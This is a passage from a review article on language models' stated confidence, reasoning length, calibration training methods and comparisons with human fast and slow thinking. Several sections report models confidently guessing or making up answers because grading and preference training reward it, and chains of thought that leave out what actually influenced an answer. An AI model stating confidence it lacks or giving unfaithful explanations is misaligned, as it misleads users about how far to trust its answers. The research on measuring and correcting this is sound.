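| Welch and colleagues | Mostly the same models with and without reasoning | All three kinds | Token probability usually worse, self-reports mixed, agreement better |
| Hobor and colleagues | The same models at different effort levels | 95% ranges | Little change |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | One model with different prompts | Stated confidence | Smaller confidence gap, unreliable ECE |
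| Lacombe and colleagues | One model with different budgets | Prediction of scientists' confidence | Predictions too high |

Studies that compare a reasoning model with a chat model can't separate the effect of thinking from that of training. Studies that vary thinking within one model start from different points, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Podolak and Verma found a large improvement when a model went from no reasoning to a few hundred tokens. Hobor and colleagues compared low effort with higher effort, so most of their models could already think at the lowest setting. Both results would make sense if the first few hundred tokens help most and later ones add little.

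Two studies compared Qwen2.5-32B with its version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and got opposite results. Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model was better calibrated on both sets of factual questions, while Zeng and colleagues found that it was worse on both.

The questions probably explain part of this. The models got roughly half to three-quarters of Yoon and colleagues' factual questions right, but only 5% to 7% of SimpleQA. A model that rarely reports confidence below 55% will look much better calibrated on questions it can usually answer. Yoon and colleagues also made the reasoning model think explicitly about its confidence before choosing a level. In Zeng and colleagues' results, the reasoning model's AUROC was about the same as the chat model's on SimpleQA and slightly higher on FreshQA, so its higher ECE doesn't mean it was worse at distinguishing right answers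 from wrong ones.

### Long chains as a warning sign

If a model thinks for longer when it is struggling, the length of its chain of thought may indicate whether the answer is right. In *U-Space* (2026), the median chain was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones across four benchmarks. But the lengths overlapped a great deal, so a long chain was only weak evidence that any one answer was wrong.

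*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* tested length as a confidence score on the competition problems in MATH-500. Length separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.93 for all eight models. It worked just as well for ordinary models as for reasoning models, so it doesn't depend on training a model to think for longer. AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 when the researchers applied the score to a benchmark they hadn't fitted it on. A 2,000-token chain may be a bad sign on an easy test but normal on a hard one.

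Hard questions lead to both longer chains and more errors, so these correlations don't mean that long thinking causes mistakes. Podolak and Verma found that making a model think longer on mathematics raised its accuracy. Cutting a long chain short could therefore make a doubtful answer worse.

Expressions of doubt are not a reliable substitute for length either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 chains from 15 models and found that training models to think made them acknowledge uncertainty more often. These acknowledgements were often either unrelated to whether the answer was right or more common when it was wrong. Well-calibrated statements of confidence were one of the strongest signs of a correct answer.

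### Whether brief thinking goes with overconfidence

Making a model answer with little or no thinking tends to make it overconfident. Podolak and Verma found that a model's stated confidence in these conditions was barely better than chance at identifying mistakes. Yoon and colleagues found that stopping models early gave worse calibration than letting them finish. The evidence comes mostly from small and medium-sized open models, and it is much stronger for the difference between no thinking and some thinking than for that between a moderate amount and a lot.

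The answer is less clear when a model chooses to think briefly. Zeng and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence after shorter reasoning, as did Guan and colleagues for questions with several solutions. But shorter reasoning also tends to end in right answers, so the higher confidence may be justified. Suppose a model averages 95% confidence and 90% accuracy after short reasoning, and 80% confidence and 55% accuracy after long reasoning. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 5 points after short reasoning and by 25 points after long reasoning, so it is more overconfident when it thinks longer, even though it states less confidence. A correlation between brevity and confidence therefore isn't enough to establish that brief reasoning makes a model overconfident.

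To test whether longer thinking makes confidence more accurate, researchers could give one reasoning model several thousand questions, some testing recall and others requiring written working. They would first let the model choose how long to think and record the length of its chain of thought on each question. They would then have it answer every question with no thinking, half its usual chain, the full chain and a chain forced to twice the usual length, and count the tokens it actually wrote. At each length, they would record the model's stated confidence and how often its repeated answers agreed. A fixed reply format would prevent unusable answers from distorting the comparison.

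The most informative cases would be questions the model answered the same way at every thinking length, because its accuracy on them would be constant. If its confidence fell on the wrong answers and stayed the same on the right ones, longer thinking would be improving its judgement of its own answers. If confidence rose equally on both, longer thinking would just be making the model surer of the answer it already had, whether or not it was right. If confidence didn't change, any improvement in calibration on the other questions would probably come from better answers.

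Replacing the extra reasoning with the same amount of filler would show whether the content of the reasoning mattered. *U-Space* gives a reason to include this control. It lengthened reasoning chains without adding information that should affect certainty, and two kinds of automatic uncertainty score moved in opposite directions because they combined the measurements differently. If stated confidence also changed with filler, the model would be responding partly to the length of the text.

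## Why models sound certain, and how training can change it

Longer thinking can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training about admitting doubt. The usual grading and reward methods do little to encourage models to admit it.

### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They blame the way developers test models for such guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of a date can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so guessing gives it a higher expected score however unsure it is. Of the ten popular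 tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave partial credit.

They propose charging for errors. The test-maker chooses a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure should then abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it would average 0.2 points. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

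Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests for language models to state the threshold in their instructions. They think adding more specialised hallucination tests would achieve little while the main tests still reward guessing.

Their argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it leaves out the hedges. A test that checks only the final answer gives "21, but I'm guessing" the same mark as "21", so the model loses no marks by hedging. Preference training may explain the confident tone better. People compare answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can get more reward for making up a plausible answer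 than for admitting it doesn't know.

### What happens when only correctness counts

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is the same whether the model's stated confidence is 99% or 55%, so it doesn't push that confidence towards the model's accuracy.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. The model's accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. The confidence it reported after training had an expected calibration error (ECE) and a Brier score of 0.37 each, and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that is right 63% of the time and always reports 100% confidence would get exactly these scores. Before training, the model's average confidence was probably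 about 93%, so training removed the little doubt it had expressed.

*CALIBER* shows the same pattern in a different family of models. A 30-billion-parameter model trained for correctness on mathematics answered only 5% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.94, which implies an average confidence of about 99%.

Only some of Damani and colleagues' results support their claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. On HotpotQA, expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46.

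The training reward couldn't have directly favoured high confidence, because the models didn't state any confidence during training. This explains why training didn't correct their overconfidence, but not why it grew. It may have grown because training on correctness makes models' answers less varied, including the numbers they give when asked how sure they are.

OpenAI's own documents also contain some evidence that training can harm calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint a 2023 chart from the company in which GPT-4's token probabilities for multiple-choice options were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The chart does not cover stated confidence. Damani and colleagues say that reasoning models tend to be worse calibrated and hallucinate more than models without reasoning training. Their sources include OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a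 safety report published with the models.

### Certainty as the default

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) looks for the source of a model's certainty in its internals. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, short stories such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box. The right response to 300 of the 450 stories was to express uncertainty.

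The researchers let the model express uncertainty in three ways, and how often it was wrongly certain varied greatly between them. They then looked for features, patterns of activity inside the network, that pushed the model towards "might" or "could" and away from "is". They strengthened the 20 most important features in cases where the model had been wrongly certain.

| How the model could express uncertainty | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected by strengthening the features |
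|---|---|---|
| A word such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| A score below 5, where 5 means certain | 80% | 1 of 241 |

When the researchers suppressed the same 20 features in stories the model had handled correctly, its correct expressions of uncertainty fell from 99% to zero. The model still expressed certainty every time it should have when they suppressed the 20 features most specific to certainty. They conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small set of features has to override it. If so, the model can sound certain just because those features weren't active enough, even if nothing inside it represents a high chance of being right.

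The same model expressed unjustified certainty about the same stories 14% of the time in words and 80% in numbers, which suggests that stated confidence isn't a direct reading of one internal state. The form of the question evidently affects the answer a great deal. But the 80% may be an overestimate, because the researchers asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model that was sure the story didn't settle the question could reasonably have written 5.

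The near-total failure to correct the scores is also ambiguous. The network already gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 in these cases, so strengthening the features may have been too weak to change the score. And because the researchers chose the features for their effect on words such as "might", some may control wording more than they represent uncertainty. But they also produced "I don't know" in 30 cases, which suggests that they do more than choose between verbs. The study covers one small model that wasn't allowed to reason before answering, and Podolak and Verma found that even a few hundred tokens of reasoning can make stated confidence much more informative.

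*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that some information about uncertainty is lost when a model writes its confidence as a number. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B for its confidence in its answers to mathematics problems as a decimal, such as 0.9. The numbers it wrote had an AUROC of 0.64. When the researchers instead averaged the possible digits, weighting each by the probability the model had given it, AUROC rose to 0.77 without further training, but ECE improved only from 0.47 to 0.44. The averages were therefore better than the written numbers at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but they were still much too high.

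### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a method called RLCR, which adds the Brier score to the usual reward for correctness. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, then:

reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

The researchers prove that a model can't increase its expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states exactly p. That maximum is p², so a more probable answer always has a higher expected reward. This doesn't hold for every scoring rule that rewards honest confidence. With the common logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence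 would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

Training on this reward reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement didn't depend on writing more. The trained model normally analysed its uncertainty before stating its confidence, using an average of 249 tokens. When the researchers told it to skip that analysis, it used 113 tokens and its ECE rose only to 0.09. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty barely helped, with an ECE of 0.34. This is good evidence that a model can give short responses with well-calibrated confidence if its training rewarded calibration, and that asking for more reflection is a poor substitute for that training.

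The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions, where ECE was still 0.21. The model also sometimes gave incompatible answers with high confidence on different attempts at the same question.

CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence before and after thinking. During training, the model attempts every question several times. The target for the confidence it states before thinking is the share of those attempts that succeed. The target for the confidence it states after thinking is 100% if that particular attempt was right and 0% if it was wrong. The model earns a reward of 1 minus the squared error for each statement, plus rewards for answering correctly and following the format.

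On unfamiliar questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points after thinking when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. Thinking helped the model judge its answers, but the adjustment was small. Swapping the two targets worsened expected calibration error (ECE) on all three unfamiliar question sets at both model sizes. But on the familiar mathematics questions, the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped.

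Rewarding a model for accurate confidence works only if it sometimes states different levels of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that their stated confidence clustered around a few high values even when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of a value in proportion to how often the model already writes it. A model that writes "30%" once in a thousand responses will therefore learn very slowly to write it more often, even when that would earn the most reward.

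Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples with a wider range of confidence before reinforcement learning. The researchers collect 50 of the model's own answers to each question and find the share that are right. They then give each answer a new confidence, halfway between that share and either 100% (if the answer is right) or 0% (if it is wrong). If 30 are right, the right answers get 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which still averages to the true success rate of 60%. The training set contains equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. The model learns confidence from all of them but reasoning only from the right answers, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

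Using CalibSFT before any of five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR, improved both ECE and AUROC. CalibSFT is less useful alone. On unfamiliar questions, it reduced ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model was less overconfident overall, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, avoids written numbers by adding two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence figure is the model's probability for the high token divided by its combined probability for both, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give 75%. The training loss is the squared difference between this figure and the same kind of halfway target that CalibSFT uses. Because the figure is computed directly from the model's probabilities, the researchers can calculate how to adjust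 the model to bring the figure closer to the target. With a written number, they can only reward or penalise what the model wrote.

In mathematics, CREDO produced 372 distinct levels of confidence, compared with 15 for RLCR. This lets a developer choose much more precisely which answers to withhold. On the half of the questions each model was most confident about, CREDO was right 98.6% of the time and RLCR 95.2%.

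But a simpler method came close to matching CREDO's calibration. The researchers trained a model only for correctness and added a separate predictor of whether each answer was right. This method had an ECE of 0.106, compared with 0.094 for CREDO. So a model that hasn't been trained to state its confidence may still contain most of the information needed to estimate how likely its answers are to be right.

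The table shows ECE for each method against a comparison method. The rows use different models and questions, so they don't show which method is best.

| Method | Comparison | Familiar kinds of question | Unfamiliar kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Training on correctness alone | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| CALIBER, 7 billion parameters | Best method with one confidence statement | 0.059 → 0.028 | 0.121 → 0.082 on TriviaQA, 0.464 → 0.296 on SimpleQA |
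| CalibSFT followed by RLCR | RLCR alone | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| CREDO | RLCR | 0.167 → 0.094 | 0.170 → 0.117 |

In the 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's advantage nearly disappeared on familiar questions, with an ECE of 0.022 against 0.023 for the best alternative. However, CALIBER distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, while that alternative hardly did. On SimpleQA, another method had a lower ECE than CALIBER at this size. The researchers used the familiar test questions to choose which version of each model to report, so the scores on those questions are probably somewhat optimistic.

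All four methods need training questions with answers that can be checked automatically, which rules out much of what people ask about. The largest model tested has 30 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the methods would work in the leading commercial models. The weaker results on unfamiliar questions matter most to users, because an overconfident answer does the most harm when the user can't easily check it.

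### How readers respond to length and tone

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. When people saw the model's default explanations, they tended to overestimate the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

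A bare "21" may therefore persuade people less than the same answer with a page of working. Length is a poor guide to reliability, since models tend to write longer chains of thought when they get a question wrong. An explanation written for a user isn't the same as a chain of thought, but a reader could easily take several paragraphs of working as a sign of care when the model was having difficulty with the question.

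The researchers then adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Better calibration can help users, but only if the text they read reflects it. CREDO's estimate, for example, is a ratio of two token probabilities, and it would not affect what users read unless the developer displayed it or used it to change the wording.

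Readers' preferences could also undo some of the benefit. If the people who rate answers for preference training share those preferences, they will reward long, confident answers that are no more accurate. A model trained for calibration and then for preference might end up sounding too certain again.

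## How the comparison with human fast and slow judgement holds up

Readers also judge a model's answers by what they know about human thinking. Many people call a direct answer "System 1" and a long chain of thought "System 2", terms from the psychology of judgement. These labels suggest that quick answers come from habit, that longer thinking corrects them, and that answers that come easily also seem certain. Psychologists have had to revise parts of this account even for human thinking.

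### What dual-process theory claims

Dual-process theories in psychology divide thought into fast, intuitive processes and slow, deliberate ones. Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). His System 1 works automatically and with little effort, while System 2 handles tasks that need attention, such as multiplying 17 by 24. He presents the two systems as useful fictions, not separate parts of the brain.

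The standard example is a puzzle that asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10. Kahneman reports that more than half of the students who tried this at Harvard, MIT and Princeton gave the wrong answer. His explanation is that 10 cents comes to mind automatically and many people never make the small effort of checking it.

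*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines the distinction more narrowly. Deliberate processing, unlike intuitive processing, requires working memory, the small mental store people use to hold and manipulate information. Deliberate processing is also typically slower and more accurate, but neither difference is part of the definition, and an expert's intuition can be right where careful reasoning goes wrong. Under this definition, the time an answer took doesn't establish which kind of processing produced it.

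### Quick answers that are already right

If deliberation normally corrects intuition, people who solve such puzzles should start with the wrong answer and then change it. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this in four experiments, which Jarrett (2016) describes in *Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic*. In one question, a group contains 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers, and someone picked from it is strong. Is this person more likely to be a technician or a boxer? The stereotype suggests a boxer, but there are 199 technicians for every boxer, so boxers would have to be 199 times as likely as technicians to be strong for the odds to be even.

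Participants answered twice. In one experiment, they had only three seconds for the first answer, and in another they also had to memorise a grid pattern to occupy their working memory. They could take as long as they liked over the second answer.

People were wrong both times in about half of cases, right both times in about 30%, and corrected a wrong first answer in only about 10%. So roughly three-quarters of the correct final answers had been right from the start. Bago and De Neys later ran seven studies on the bat-and-ball puzzle itself and again found that many people who solved it had already done so under time pressure.

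With only two options, some of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. But people answered differently when the stereotype and the numbers conflicted than when the two agreed, so they weren't all guessing. Some people may also have deliberated a little despite the deadline and the memory task, which is harder to rule out.

De Neys argued in 2023 that there is no good evidence that some answers can be reached only by deliberating. In his model, a problem triggers several intuitions that vary in strength. If one is much stronger than the others, the person gives that answer without deliberating. If two are about equally strong, the person feels unsure and deliberates until the uncertainty has fallen far enough.

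More than 30 commentaries appeared with his article. One objection was that few researchers still hold the view he was attacking. Another was that the quick answers may not be logical. In 2022, Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues had found that people's judgements were affected as much by arguments that merely resembled valid ones as by valid ones. A quick right answer might therefore come from a surface cue. The same doubt applies when a model names the right fact without first working out the fact on which that answer depends.

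The best psychological evidence linking speed to confidence comes from Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011). In four experiments with 300 people in total, participants gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then reconsidered it for as long as they wanted. Answers that came faster felt more right. People spent less time rethinking those answers and changed them less often. This would explain why people are often confident in their snap judgements, but this explanation depends on them noticing how easily the answer came.

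### People also give reasons that weren't the causes

In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

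Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting those they only reported suspecting afterwards. Some of their reasons referred to features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

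These experiments resemble the hint experiments on models, in which the researcher knows what influenced the answer and the explanation often leaves it out. Such omissions therefore don't distinguish models from people. But the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, while a chain of thought comes before the final answer and can change it. The shoppers' explanations are more like those a model writes after answering.

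### Models and trick questions

Researchers have also used the bat-and-ball puzzle to test language models. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, compared 455 people with ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. They wrote 150 new puzzles based on three well-known ones. In one, the bats in a cave double in number every day and fill it after 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59.

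| | Right | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, told to give only the answer | 88% | 10% |

The largest GPT-3 model gave the tempting wrong answer more often than people did. It normally answered in a phrase or a sentence. When the researchers told it to use algebra, the share of tempting answers fell from 80% to 29%, but only 28% of its answers were right, because it often set up or solved the equations badly. These results are consistent with a model that answers too quickly by default and improves when it works through the problem.

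The last row of the table fits the comparison less well. GPT-4 still got 88% right without writing a chain of thought, so most of its success didn't depend on one. Hagendorff and colleagues interpret this as well-developed intuition, like that of a person who has seen many such puzzles.

GPT-4 might instead have done the sums without writing them out. The bat-and-ball puzzle takes only a subtraction and a halving, and some models can do more dependent steps than that in a direct answer. The researchers rule this out because they say models lack the mechanisms to deliberate internally, which was easier to assume in 2023 than it is now.

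The model might also have learned a rule for each kind of puzzle. An earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), includes this example: if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4? The answer is 7 hours, a number already in the question. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after it was shown two solved examples of this kind, probably because it had learned which number to repeat.

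The researchers also used 50 questions containing a false assumption, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, when the building is in Barcelona. GPT-3 missed the false assumption 72% of the time, while GPT-4 gave a correct response to 88% of the questions. These questions vary much more than the puzzles do, so a simple rule is a less likely explanation.

All these models predate the reasoning models in use today. On *BrainBench* (2026), a newer set of trick questions, extended thinking had mixed results. It helped when the model had to consider what a speaker meant, but on some questions about physics or the scope of a phrase, the model abandoned a correct first answer after further reasoning.

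A model can also make humanlike errors without having two systems. The Wason task asks which cards someone must turn over to check a rule, and people do better when the rule is realistic. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, several models without a separate reasoning mode also did better with realistic rules. Among the people tested, only those who answered more slowly did better than chance on the realistic rules. A slow mode may therefore explain the effect in people, but something else must have produced it in these models.

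### Human response times and chain length

If reasoning models deliberate as people do, they should write more on the problems that take people longer. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT first reported this pattern for four kinds of problem in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. In 2025 they extended the finding to seven kinds, from arithmetic to visual puzzles. They timed people's responses and counted the models' tokens, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

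*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains with human response times. Within one kind of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. This implies that chain length accounts for about a third of the variation in how long people take. Between kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure comes from only seven data points, and almost any measure of work would rank sums below visual puzzles.

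Some of that could come from reading, since people take longer over longer questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) corrected for this. Arthur gave 120 people 40 questions each from a set of 160. Each question was a short story with the middle missing, and people chose which of two explanations fitted better. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The explanations were that he jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the phone is the correct answer.

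Question length correlated with response time at 0.67. After controlling for length, the correlation between reasoning models' token counts and people's response times ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. The correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek V3, a chat model that Arthur told to think step by step, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, a difference that could be due to chance. The match with human effort may therefore depend more on writing out steps than on reasoning training.

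People and models also tended to get the same questions wrong. People were right on 82.5% of the questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and on only 47.8% of those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning and hadn't memorised the answers. But each question had only two options, so 47.8% is slightly worse than guessing. Some of those questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, in which case people and models would be marked wrong together without reasoning alike.

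Hu and Wang summarise three published objections to the MIT findings. Vankov and colleagues point out that models write long chains of reasoning even for 2 + 2, which suggests a learned habit of writing at length. Another critic doubts that the written reasoning reflects the model's computation. Dujmović uses the example of a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues accept Dujmović's point and claim only that the amount of thinking rises in similar ways in models and humans.

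Hu and Wang tested whether chain length reflects only a general habit of writing at length by comparing sums that differ in small ways. Carrying a digit slows people down when a sum is in numerals, but not clearly when it is in words. The chains of gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. A general habit wouldn't produce this, so chain length seems to respond to how hard a problem is.

Their main experiment is less informative. They set two gpt-oss models to low, medium and high effort and found that the match with human response times hardly changed. But the effort setting also barely changed the length of the chains, and on arithmetic it made almost no difference. They acknowledge that an unchanged correlation is uninformative in this case, yet conclude that the match is fixed during training. Gema and colleagues, by contrast, found that high effort made gpt-oss-120b's chains much longer on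 questions involving a user's preferences, so the effect of the setting evidently depends on the task.

Earlier work that Hu and Wang describe provides better evidence that training matters. When smaller models learned to imitate the long chains of a reasoning model, the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 in the original models to 0.34 in the imitators. The smaller models learned to write long chains but were worse at writing them for the right problems.

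These correlations also reveal little about when people and models stop thinking. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, finds that both spend longer on harder questions. But when Wang compares responses to the same question, people tend to give up where models keep going. If a hard question gets a short answer, a person may therefore have stopped trying, while a model may have misjudged the question or had a setting that discouraged thinking.

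### Tasks where thinking makes things worse

People do better on some tasks without deliberation. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chain of thought also hurts models' performance on six such tasks from the psychological literature.

| Task | Why thinking may hurt people | Effect of a chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether letter strings follow a hidden pattern | The pattern is hard to put into words | Worse in most models |
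| Recognising a face | Words describe faces poorly | Worse in all six models |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Explaining favours simple rules | Slower learning |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | Explaining how both statements could be true hides it | Mostly better |
| Judging how far to tilt a glass of water | Imagining the movement works better | About the same |
| Choosing between options with many features | Too much to remember | Mostly better |

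In the first task, a model saw 15 strings that followed a pattern and had to judge whether a new one did too, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it wrote a chain of thought, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well with or without one. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on a smaller set on which GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning. This gap is the largest in the paper, but it is between two different models, so it may not be due to thinking alone.

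The comparison predicted that a chain of thought would do harm in six tasks, and it did clear harm in three. That is a real success for the comparison, because a chain of thought usually helps or makes little difference. The failures on the other three tasks also make sense, since models know more formal logic than most of the participants, have no body with which to imagine tilting a glass, and can keep track of a long list of features. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human results can suggest which tasks to examine but can't reliably predict what will happen in them.

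*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that longer reasoning goes with more failures on tasks that involve understanding other people's beliefs. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of them and that the pattern doesn't only reflect models writing more on hard questions. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification.

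On other tasks, thinking makes models better and more like people. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models gather evidence and then decide under uncertainty. Extended reasoning was the main difference between strong and weak models, and it improved how they drew conclusions from the evidence.

### Training models to answer in either style

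In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to prefer either intuitive or deliberate answers, rather than comparing existing models with people. They wrote 2,000 questions, each with an answer in both styles. For a question about whether a fasting diet works, the intuitive answer calls the diet "obviously effective" because celebrities use it, while the deliberate answer discusses evidence and individual health.

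The deliberate versions did better at arithmetic and at puzzles with symbols, while the intuitive versions did better at common-sense questions. As the researchers shifted the mix of training answers from one kind to the other, accuracy changed steadily.

It is less clear that the experiment has much to do with fast and slow thinking. GPT-4o wrote most of the training answers from definitions in Kahneman's book, and an expert revised only about a fifth of them. The researchers also edited the answers so that the two styles averaged almost the same length, 82 and 84 tokens. The intuitive examples therefore gave a model about as much room to reason as the deliberate ones, and differed from them in content and tone.

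The intuitive models gave more definite answers, while the deliberate ones expressed more uncertainty. Since the training examples had the same length, the models probably learned this difference in tone from the wording. A model can therefore learn to link intuition with certainty from a description of human psychology, without anything inside it that makes easy answers feel right.

### Biases under larger thinking budgets

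Psychologists have often blamed biases in judgement on intuition that deliberation failed to correct. If a chain of thought works like human deliberation, more of it should make a model less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 12,350 requests to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series.

He used 30 business scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each has a neutral version and a version with something added that shouldn't matter, such as an arbitrary number before an estimate. The model chooses from a scale of 7 or 11 options, and Kraishan ran each version ten times. The bias score is:

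bias = (average choice with the addition − average choice without it) / (number of options − 1)

A positive score means the model's choices shifted in the direction people's choices usually do. If an arbitrary number raises the average choice from 4.0 to 5.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. A score of zero means the addition had no effect.

Kraishan requested thinking budgets of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded how many thinking tokens the four reasoning models actually wrote. The table shows the averages.

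| Requested budget | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

When the requested budget grew eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Claude's thinking grew by about 42%, DeepSeek-R1's by 4% and GPT-5.1's by 2%. The requests went through an intermediary service that turns a token budget into an effort level for OpenAI's models, and all three budgets seem to have become the same level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept thinking at a budget of zero, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of its replies. An experimenter who relied on these settings to compare short and long thinking would have compared nearly equal amounts for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1.

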